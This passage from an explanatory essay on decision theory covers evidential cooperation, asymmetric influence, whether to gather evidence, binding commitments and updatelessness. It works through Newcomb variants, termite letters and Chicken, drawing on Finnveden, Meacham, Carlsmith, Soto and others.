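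He also points to parallels elsewhere in evidential cooperation. Alice will favor people who think *she* is powerful, but won't necessarily help people she thinks are powerful. Since she must exist to have power, she will also favor people who think she is likely to exist over people she thinks are likely to exist.

### How influence could run one way

Such lopsided beliefs can arise without anyone making a mistake, because people have seen different things. In another of Finnveden's examples, three people stand in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on her right. Before choosing, each learns whether the person on her right paid. To start, someone picked at random gets a made-up report, which is equally likely to be good or bad.

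Alice now has good evidence about what Carol, on her right, has done, so her own choice gives her little further evidence about Carol. She has no such evidence about Bob, on her left, so her choice is still substantial evidence about him. Only Bob can send her money, and she pays because her paying is evidence that he will pay too. The effect is weaker than in a larger circle because there is a one-in-three chance that the report Alice received was the made-up one.

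People in this example observe one another's choices, which breaks the no-prediction assumption. The example therefore illustrates how one-way influence could arise, but the rest of the analysis doesn't cover it. Finnveden also suggests a more general reason not to expect symmetry. If correlations are only a matter of what each agent believes, two agents may rely on different intuitions about a strange subject. He allows that there may be constraints on rational belief that often force the two agents' estimates to match.

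### Which influence is worth testing?

Now suppose the three people aren't sure whether their influence is real. Alice's influence on Bob, Bob's on Carol, and Carol's on Alice are each independently 1 or 0 with equal probability. Anyone can buy a test of any of the three influences for $0.10 per test. Finnveden assumes that everyone first commits to a policy that specifies which tests to buy and what to do after each possible result.

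Without testing, Alice's average influence is still 0.5, and helping Carol is still worth $0.50. Since she helps Carol only in order to influence Bob, it seems natural for her to test her own influence first, and keep her dollar if it isn't real. This would save her 50 cents on average. But the policy she would be following is "help only if your own influence is real", and if Bob follows it too, he will test his influence on Carol. Half the time he will find that he has none, and won't send Alice anything. She therefore receives $3 only if her influence on Bob and his on Carol are both real, which has a probability of one quarter. The policy is worth

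0.25 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.15

She does much better to test Carol's influence on her, and help Carol only if it is real. If Bob follows the same policy, he tests Alice's influence on him, and helps her only if it is real. He will then refuse to help her only in the cases where her choice had no bearing on his anyway. The policy is worth

0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.90

The table adds a policy of using both tests, which is worse than testing only the beneficiary's influence:

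| Policy | Expected gain through Bob | Expected payment to Carol | Cost of tests | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help without testing | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Help only if your own influence is real | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Help only if the beneficiary's influence is real | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| Help only if both are real | $0.75 | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.30 |

So Alice would pay up to $0.50 for a test of Carol's influence, but she wouldn't want a test of her own even if it were free, because testing her own influence would then be worth $0.25 to her and helping Carol without testing would be worth $0.50. If she were updateful and couldn't trust herself to ignore a bad result, she would pay to avoid seeing it, because her looking is evidence that Bob looks too, as in the case where either she or Bob might come to power.

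Finnveden calls the result "quite wild". It seems to suggest that an EDT agent should follow her first instinct about whom she can influence, use it to decide how interested she is in cooperating, and never think about the question again. He doesn't believe this is quite right, at least in spirit, but says it is closer to the truth than he expected. He says he is still puzzled, though he finds some reassurance in the symmetric case, where a single test covers both directions of influence and the common-sense answer holds. He is also somewhat reassured by comparing evidential cooperation to a market, where a seller wants to know who values her goods but doesn't need to study what she herself would like to buy.

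He labels his extension of the result to larger groups as speculation. If several people might be able to influence Alice, he thinks she should investigate whatever determines whether each of them can, and favor those who can. Even slight evidence would be worth using to adjust how readily she helps each person. On this view, she cares about whom she can influence only as evidence about something else, such as who can influence her.

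The conclusion probably doesn't hold where there are predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the agent wants to know how good the predictor is, which is a question about her own influence. Suppose the predictor is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time. Without further evidence, she takes one box. If she learned the predictor was no better than chance, she would take both boxes and gain $1,000, so finding out is worth $500 to her on average. The predictor doesn't fill the box to influence anyone else, so nothing like Bob's test can spoil her plan.

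### Evidence that leaves influence intact

Some evidence about Bob changes Alice's influence on him without reducing it on average. Finnveden proves this for any evidence that satisfies the no-prediction assumption. Other evidence can reduce her influence, because EDT agents can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, as Finnveden observes in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

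Take Carol's influence on Alice, as Carol sees it before any test:

d(A|C) = P(Alice helps | Carol helps) − P(Alice helps | Carol doesn't)

Let T and F be the possible results of a test. Carol's influence after the test, averaged over the results, is

P(T) × [P(Alice helps | Carol helps, T) − P(Alice helps | Carol doesn't, T)] + P(F) × [P(Alice helps | Carol helps, F) − P(Alice helps | Carol doesn't, F)]

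To compare this with d(A|C), expand each of the two terms in d(A|C) over the possible results. For example,

P(Alice helps | Carol helps) = P(T | Carol helps) × P(Alice helps | Carol helps, T) + P(F | Carol helps) × P(Alice helps | Carol helps, F)

The other term expands the same way, with "Carol doesn't" in place of "Carol helps". Under the no-prediction assumption, Carol's act is no evidence about the result, so P(T | Carol helps) and P(T | Carol doesn't) are both just P(T), and likewise for F. Substituting these and subtracting gives the average above. So the test may raise or lower Carol's influence, but her expected influence stays the same. In the circle, for instance, her influence goes from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, with equal probability. This is close to the condition that Good's theorem needed under EDT and that Viewcomb violated.

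The proof doesn't apply to evidence about what Alice herself does. If we condition on her having decided to help Carol, the probability that she helps is 1 whatever Carol does, so Carol's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. If we condition on her having decided not to, it is 0 − 0 = 0. Either way, Carol seems to have no influence on her. If Alice used this figure, she would conclude she had no reason to help Carol. If Bob and Carol did the same, nobody would help, and each would lose the $2 they had gained from the circle.

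A hint about what Alice does is also harmful, though less so. Suppose Carol thinks Alice is 75% likely to help if Carol helps and 25% likely if she doesn't. A witness who is right 90% of the time then reports whether Alice helped. If he reports that she did, these probabilities become about 96% and 75%. If he reports that she didn't, they become 25% and about 4%. In both cases, Carol's influence falls from 0.5 to about 0.21, which is too little to make a $1 payment worthwhile.

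This may explain a puzzle. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that learning a lot about one's partner is bad for evidential cooperation but good for classic acausal trade, in which agents without contact usually want to verify that the other is cooperating. The post tentatively attributes this difference to the kind of thing learned in each case. Finnveden's proof supports that explanation by showing that Alice's expected influence can survive her learning how Bob thinks, but not her learning what he has done.

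Based on the proof, Finnveden guesses that Alice can safely update Carol's prior on anything except Alice's own act and its effects. The proof shows that such evidence doesn't systematically make Alice neglect Carol, but not that gathering it is always worthwhile. For example, a test of Alice's influence on Bob leaves her expected influence at 0.5, yet she is still worse off if she and Bob both act on tests of their own influence.

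### What could such a test be?

In the examples so far, agents learn about their correlations by pressing a button. Finnveden suggests two things this might correspond to in reality. In the simpler one, Alice knows that her decisions correlate with those of certain algorithms and not with others, but she doesn't know which kind Bob uses. Reading about how he makes decisions would then give her ordinary evidence, as a weather forecast does.

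In the other, Alice already has all the information she will ever get about both algorithms, but doesn't know how to turn it into conditional probabilities. The test would reveal what she would conclude after thinking it through. This is much harder to fit into the standard Bayesian model, because an ideal Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth. If she knew both algorithms in full, she could deduce what each of them does, and would learn nothing about Bob from her own choice. Real agents can't make all these deductions, and theories of logical uncertainty are attempts to describe how they should reason before they have made them. But Alice may be confused about philosophy as well as logic. Finnveden says that even formal methods for logical uncertainty don't cover that, and he expects anyone who studied such cases closely to run into strange problems.

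If Alice reflected for long enough, she might work out what Bob does, and her influence would disappear. Finnveden therefore stipulates that her conclusion "on reflection" must come from reflection that stops before she learns too much. She also couldn't check this conclusion against experience, because her perceived influence is the difference between what Bob does if she pays and what he does if she doesn't, and only one of these will happen.

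Such questions matter a good deal for cooperation with distant agents. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden imagines that Alice values only paperclips, and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Elsewhere, Bob values only staples, and both items cost him $6. If there were only the two of them, with an influence of 0.1 on each other, the product of influence and leverage would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, and they would have no deal. But suppose the universe contains vast numbers of agents like Alice and vast numbers like Bob, and that each has an influence of 0.2 on others of their own kind. When Alice makes staples, most of what she gives up is the paperclips that other agents like her would have made. The condition for a deal then becomes

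(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5 > 1

so they can cooperate. Doubling or halving all the influences leaves this figure unchanged, because only their ratios matter. Alice therefore has no use for evidence that she is more or less correlated with everybody. She wants evidence about how her correlation with agents like Bob compares with her correlation with agents like herself. If influence within each group were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the product would be about 0.38, and they would have no deal.

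People who think about evidential cooperation disagree about how correlated agents are with those who don't share their values. DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with his own, though he is quite uncertain. If the ratio were 10% on both sides, a deal would require the product of the two leverages to be more than 100. It isn't clear what observation would settle the disagreement, so most of the evidence these agents would want is philosophical, which is the kind the Bayesian model handles worst.

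### Tests for an updateful agent

The policies in the circle assume that everyone can commit to how they will act on the results, but an updateful agent can't. If Alice takes a test in the morning and decides in the afternoon whether to pay Bob, she will by then know the result and know that she chose to take the test. She will also consider the correlations of her afternoon choice rather than those of her morning choice. In the afternoon, she will help those who can influence her then, regardless of who could influence her in the morning.

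Finnveden therefore adds the condition that the evidence an updateful agent wants must bear on the correlations of both her present and her later self. Suppose Alice and Bob are each considering the test that shows whether their influence is 0.5 or 0.1, and they think the two values are equally likely. If the result applies to Alice's choices in both the morning and the afternoon, the test is worth up to 25 cents to her, as before, because in the afternoon she will pay in exactly the cases where she would have wanted to in the morning.

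If the result applies only to the morning, the test is useless. In the afternoon, Alice has no reason to act on it, so she will do the same thing whatever the result is.

If the result applies only to the afternoon, Alice has no influence on Bob in the morning and expects to gain nothing from any payment her later self makes. According to Finnveden, she then has no reason to gather the evidence. In this example, she would even pay to avoid it. Without the test, her influence in the afternoon will be 0.3 and she will keep her dollar, but with it she has a 50% chance of finding that her influence is 0.5 and paying Bob. In the morning, she counts this as an average loss of 50 cents, for the same reason that she didn't want to read the report Dora had read.

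But the same reasoning can also lead her to look. If the two possible results were 0.9 and 0.1, her influence in the afternoon would be 0.5 without the test, and she would pay. Taking the test would give her a 50% chance of discovering that her influence was only 0.1 and keeping her dollar. So in the morning she would pay up to 50 cents for the test, even though she doesn't care about the correlations it measures, because the result might stop her later self from acting on them.

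The two selves can be correlated with different people. A test might show that Carol can influence Alice in the morning, and that someone else with Carol's values can influence her in the afternoon. Finnveden thinks it will often be good for Alice to take such a test, because her later self will then have her own reasons to serve the values Alice wants to serve now.

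## Commitment and updatelessness as remedies

An agent who distrusts how her later self will act on some information can safely look at it if she can settle beforehand what that self will do. She might sign a contract or leave the decision to a machine that will carry out her instructions. She might also be the kind of agent who sticks to the best plan without either, though this can mean turning down money she can see in front of her.

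### Binding before looking

"Binding" is the ability to fix one's later acts irrevocably. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue that rational people who lack this ability are vulnerable to exploitation in some situations. In one of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any given piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would eat 99.9% of the apple and stay in Eden.

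*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) explains binding as having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a plan. Willpower isn't enough, because an EDT agent with perfect resolve still follows EDT at every step, so she can only carry out plans that EDT would have had her carry out anyway. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz compares a bound person to an automaton that no longer decides anything when the time comes.

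In Viewcomb, an EDT agent who could bind herself to take one box whatever she saw would do so and then look for free. If the predictor is as accurate about people who bind themselves as about everyone else, her commitment is good evidence that the million is there, even though the predictor has already filled the box. A CDT agent would bind herself only if the predictor had not yet made the forecast. Meacham adds that in Arntzenius's baseball case, an EDT agent would bind herself to back the Yankees before the predictor spoke, and so come out ahead.

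In the case where either Alice or Bob comes to power, the promise was already binding, so Alice only has to sign before she reads the document. Suppose the document also contains advice worth 20 cents to her, and she thinks Bob has an 80% chance of signing before he reads if she signs before reading, and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Signing and never reading is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.70. Reading first is worth 0.2 × $1.50 + $0.20 = $0.50. Signing and then reading is worth $0.70 + $0.20 = $0.90.

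| Case | The best she can expect without binding before she looks | What she can expect if she binds herself and then looks |
|---|---|---|
| Viewcomb, with a fee of $1 for not looking | $899,999 | $900,000 |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Dora's report, if it is worth 50 cents to Alice as an investor | $9.00 | $9.50 |
| The document that names next year's winner | $0.70 | $0.90 |

In Dora's case, Alice binds herself in the morning to keep her dollar, so her keeping it is no evidence about how readers respond to the report's argument. Binding is worth v to her if the report is worth less than $1, because she can now read it without loss. If the report is worth more than that, she would have read it anyway, and binding saves her the dollar she would have sent to Dora.

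### Binding that fails or comes too late

A binding commitment protects an agent from her own later acts, but it doesn't help if other people react to her looking. In the envelope game, Bob leaves when he sees Alice open an envelope, even if she has secretly bound herself to cooperate, and she gets 1 instead of 5. She needs a commitment that Bob can see. Even a visible commitment doesn't help when a predictor rewards people simply for refusing to look.

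An agent can also be too late to want a commitment. If an opinion poll has already given Alice a 70% chance of power, she expects signing the promise to leave her worse off, so she doesn't want to bind herself. John, the prisoner with the warning lights, would bind himself not to pay if he could do so before the first light. At that point he thinks torture is 50% likely whether or not he is someone who will pay on red, and paying would cost him $1.09 on average. Once he has seen red, he would rather pay and get the good news that comes with it.

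Meacham describes an agent who has known since the beginning of her life what the predictor put in the boxes. If the predictor left out the large prize, she never expects to get rich by taking one box, so she never wants to commit to doing so.

Someone who has never heard of predictors can't commit in advance to how she will act when she faces one. Schwarz considers whether we should all follow the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's recommendation and commit now to one-boxing, in case we ever face Newcomb's problem. He answers that this depends on what else we may face. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon works out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts the million in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes. You can then take the opaque box alone or both boxes, and everyone takes both. Committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000.

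Suppose a person is sure to meet either Newcomb's predictor or this demon, and neither makes mistakes. If the chance of meeting the demon is q, committing to take one box in Newcomb's problem brings her an expected gain of (1 − q) × $999,000 and an expected loss of q × $1,000,000. She should commit if q is below a threshold just under one half. Schwarz sees no reason to think the demon less likely than the predictor. A reader of his blog replied that we meet something like the predictor whenever people decide whether to trust us, and hardly ever meet anything like the demon. This seems right about ordinary life, and it makes a modest commitment to being trustworthy look sensible, but we can infer much less from it about strange situations that nobody has met yet.

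### What a designed successor would need

A contract works well when Alice can list what might happen and say what she wants done in each case. Otherwise, she would do better to build an agent that can learn more than she knows and still act for her. According to Finnveden, this agent, called son-of-EDT, would keep serving the people Alice was correlated with when she built it, or the people who could influence her then if influence runs only one way. The agent is more useful to her if it can investigate who those people were.

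As in the case of the two appointed agents, each side can pay $1 to send the other $10. Suppose Alice thinks that her influence on Bob's choice of successor is either 0.5 or 0, with equal probability. A successor that always pays is then worth 0.25 × $10 − $1 = $1.50 more to her than one that never pays. If she and Bob can both build successors that investigate whether the influence is real and pay only if it is, such a successor is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × $10 − $1) = $2 more to her than one that never pays.

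As in the circle, Finnveden would allow updating on anything except Alice's own act and its effects. But he isn't sure what the exact algorithm would look like, and the rule has at least two gaps.

The first concerns the effects of her act. The successor's existence and much of what it will observe result from Alice's choice. If it finds last week's payment to Bob in its accounts, it can infer that she built an agent that pays, and it must not update on that. It may still need the accounts for other purposes, so somebody would have to specify how it can use them without using what they reveal about her choice.

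The other gap appears if Alice's successor learns what Bob deployed. That isn't downstream of anything Alice did, so the rule seems to let her successor use it. But then the successor's choice no longer seems to make any difference to the probability that Bob built an agent that pays. If Bob's successor reasons the same way about Alice, neither pays. The no-prediction assumption excludes such news, since the successor's choice is evidence about it. So the rule is safe only where the assumption holds, and a successor that spends years gathering information will probably violate it.

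The successor must also keep to deals that were good for Alice before she knew her bargaining position. Finnveden doesn't think this should be very difficult, but doesn't know of a nice algorithm for it. It is easy in the power case, because the successor only has to help Bob if Alice comes to power. It is harder when the successor learns from a single discovery both what would do the most good and who is in the stronger position. If Bob badly needs ore and the successor finds some under Alice's land, it should probably arrange for Bob to get it. Whether Alice should get more in return than she would have got before the discovery depends on what the two would have agreed to in ignorance, and they may never have thought about ore.

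### Following the plan without binding

Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's troubles on her inability to bind herself. Their defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, that bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. The principle would help EDT a good deal, because EDT agents who can bind themselves do well in the baseball case. But Meacham rejects it, because a Eve who could bind herself would be in a different situation. Eve would also do better if she were omniscient, and nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

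The defence might work if no theory could do better without binding, but some can. Meacham's own example, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. On its evidential version, she values a complete plan by

Value of plan = P₀(w₁ | she follows the plan) × U(w₁) + P₀(w₂ | she follows the plan) × U(w₂) + …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, and P₀ is her probability before she learned anything. The plan specifies what to do in every situation she might face, including those in which she knows more. Meacham stresses that she therefore does use what she learns when she acts, though she doesn't use it to re-evaluate the plan. This makes her updateless in the sense used earlier.

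Such an agent usually has no reason to avoid facts. Suppose *a* is the best act if she doesn't look. If she does look, she can plan to do *a* whatever she sees. Looking therefore can't leave her worse off, provided that looking and then doing *a* is as good as doing *a* without looking. Good's theorem holds again, for plans instead of single acts. In Viewcomb, she looks and takes one box. If she were one of the copies with calculators, she would read the display and still refuse the bet, so she wouldn't double count.

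In their 2017 paper on functional decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss an example that shows the contrast with an ordinary EDT agent. Termites would do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. Someone who can tell whether she has them, and can predict her choices perfectly, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if she either has termites or would pay on getting the letter, but not both. An updateful EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites.

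If termites infest one house in a hundred, such an agent gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. Beforehand, she would pay up to $990 for someone to throw the letter away unopened. An updateless agent opens her mail and doesn't pay, because the chance of termites is 1% whatever she plans to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is otherwise inclined to prefer EDT to CDT, finds this case the most troubling objection to EDT.

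Updatelessness doesn't work in every case, however. Suppose Alice has no way to bind herself before reading Dora's report. If she works out her plan in the afternoon, even using her morning probabilities, "read it and keep the dollar" is worth only $4 + v, while declining the report is worth $9. She would get $9 + v only if she had decided in the morning, for reasons unrelated to the argument, which would amount to binding herself. Reading the report and then keeping the dollar is worse for her than keeping it without reading, so the condition for the general result fails.

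### Yudkowsky and Soto on what may change one's acts

Yudkowsky has objected to the idea that updateless agents refuse to learn things. On his view, updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, because she responds to each new fact as her past self would have wanted. She should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes her for knowing, even though doing so leaves it worse off.

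He was answering Martín Soto, who had described updateless agents as scared of information. Soto agreed that this was a caricature for lay readers, since an updateless agent can plan to let a future act depend on a future fact if that looks best from her prior. But his main concern was that she must decide in advance which facts her acts may depend on. The more they depend on what she learns, the better she can respond to some situations, and the more others can exploit her. No rule settles this trade-off for every agent, because the answer depends on the agent's prior. Agents with different priors may therefore choose plans that clash badly.

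The game of Chicken illustrates Soto's point. Suppose Alice has her mirror and her rival can foresee her whole plan. If she plans to do the opposite of whatever she sees him do, he goes straight and she gets 1. If she plans to go straight whatever she sees, a rival who adjusts to her plan will swerve, and she gets 3. But if he has adopted the same plan for the same reason, they crash and get nothing. She can leave the mirror uncovered in all these cases, but she has to decide whether to act on what she sees in it before she knows what sort of rival she will meet, which is how commitment races begin.

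Yudkowsky's exception also seems too narrow. If the rival can see the mirror but not the plan, he goes straight because he correctly expects her to swerve. Going straight benefits him, so he isn't harming himself to punish her. Even an updateless Alice would then prefer no mirror, since she could expect 1.5 without it and gets 1 with it. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible when agents understand each other's plans well, since a rival then gains nothing by treating Alice worse for knowing something she won't act on.

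The two also disagree about how well very intelligent agents would coordinate. Soto accepts that greater intelligence makes many tasks easy, such as beating a human at Go. But beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. He thinks bargaining may be like this, since agents who find better ways to cooperate may also find better ways to take a little more than their share.

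### Possibilities the prior left out

A prior can also omit a possibility. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author have developed "open-minded" updatelessness for agents who discover a possibility they had never considered. Such an agent adds it to her prior, with the probability she now thinks it should have had, and asks which plan would have been best.

Suppose an agent has committed herself to taking one box because she had thought only of Newcomb's predictor. Then someone tells her about Schwarz's demon. If she decides that she should have given the demon a 10% chance, her plan was still right. If she decides on 60%, she should switch to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Seeing that a box is full gives her no such reason to revise the plan, because she had already considered that possibility. An ordinary updateless agent, by contrast, would keep her plan even though she had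 made it without thinking of the demon.

Soto doubts that this removes his trade-off. An agent who is known to revise her plans when she hears of new possibilities gives others a reason to choose carefully what she hears about. One reply is that if she knows of a specific danger, her open-minded prior can include it, and she may then conclude that she should stop revising. If she knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that revising does more harm than good. This is a fair answer for known dangers, but it doesn't guarantee that she will think of a danger in time.

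### Leaving money on the table

The drawback of updatelessness is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used it to argue that EDT agents can end up poor too. Meacham's account excludes people whose plans would make a correct prediction impossible, such as a plan to take one box only if it is empty. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, whatever is in them, so followers of either theory usually find the large prize missing and leave with $1,000. People who would take one box whatever they saw usually leave with $1,000,000. An EDT agent can foresee this, and if she could choose a rule for herself in advance, she wouldn't choose EDT. In Skyrms's term, which Meacham adopts, EDT isn't "self-recommending" here unless she can bind herself.

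An updateless agent takes one box. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, her plan is worth as much as taking one box in the ordinary problem. But nine times out of ten she will leave behind $1,000 that she can see and could pick up. The tenth time, the large box will be empty and she will get nothing. Her choice violates a principle William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you know for certain what each option will get you, you should choose the one that gets you the most.

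Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but doesn't think violating it is a decisive objection. He asks us to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. Whatever the box contains, the friend would advise taking both boxes. Someone who takes one box is therefore already going against the advice she knows an informed friend would give, and it is a fairly small step to keep doing so once she has the information herself. Carlsmith also thinks part of the dispute is verbal. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit to one box in advance, and that people with this disposition get rich. They disagree about whether the later act should be called rational, or irrational but the result of a disposition worth having.

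The reply works against someone who takes one box in the ordinary problem but not in the transparent one. A two-boxer can accept the comparison with the friend and conclude that both choices are mistakes. Carlsmith also gives an example in which sticking to a plan would do much more harm. You have a button that would destroy the world, and aliens will invade only if they predict that you won't press it in response. Being ready to press it may be the best plan. But if they invade anyway, following the plan means killing everyone, even though the invasion it was meant to deter has already begun.

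Carlsmith is more worried about which prior the agent should use. She could go back to what she believed last year, or in childhood, but she may have believed foolish things then. In some puzzles, she needs to imagine that she knows the rules of the game but not a certain digit of pi, though she may never have known the rules without also knowing the digit. Meacham suggests using the probabilities a person ought to have with no evidence at all, or those an ideal observer would start with in her place. It is hard to say what plan such a mind would choose. Carlsmith fears that once we allow plans that are certain to lose money, the best plan might include almost anything.

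This gives an agent some reason to go on updating. DiGiovanni, who defended the copy who takes the calculator bet, thinks it is not a mistake to use everything one knows unless an earlier commitment rules it out. Wei Dai has objected that agents will often want to make their successors updateless, so almost all later agents may not update. If updating were the correct way to form beliefs, Dai argues, it would be odd for almost everyone to ignore it. DiGiovanni answers that those agents will stop updating because their predecessors committed them to it, whereas we are under no such commitment.

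Dai also asks why an adult shouldn't act on the commitment she would have made at fifteen if she had known about updatelessness. DiGiovanni thinks the fifteen-year-old's point of view has no authority over someone who now knows more. On this view, an agent updates until she has a chance to bind herself, then chooses her commitments based on her beliefs at that point. If she hears about the termite letters before one arrives, she will commit not to pay. If she can't commit, she will still want someone to throw the letter away.
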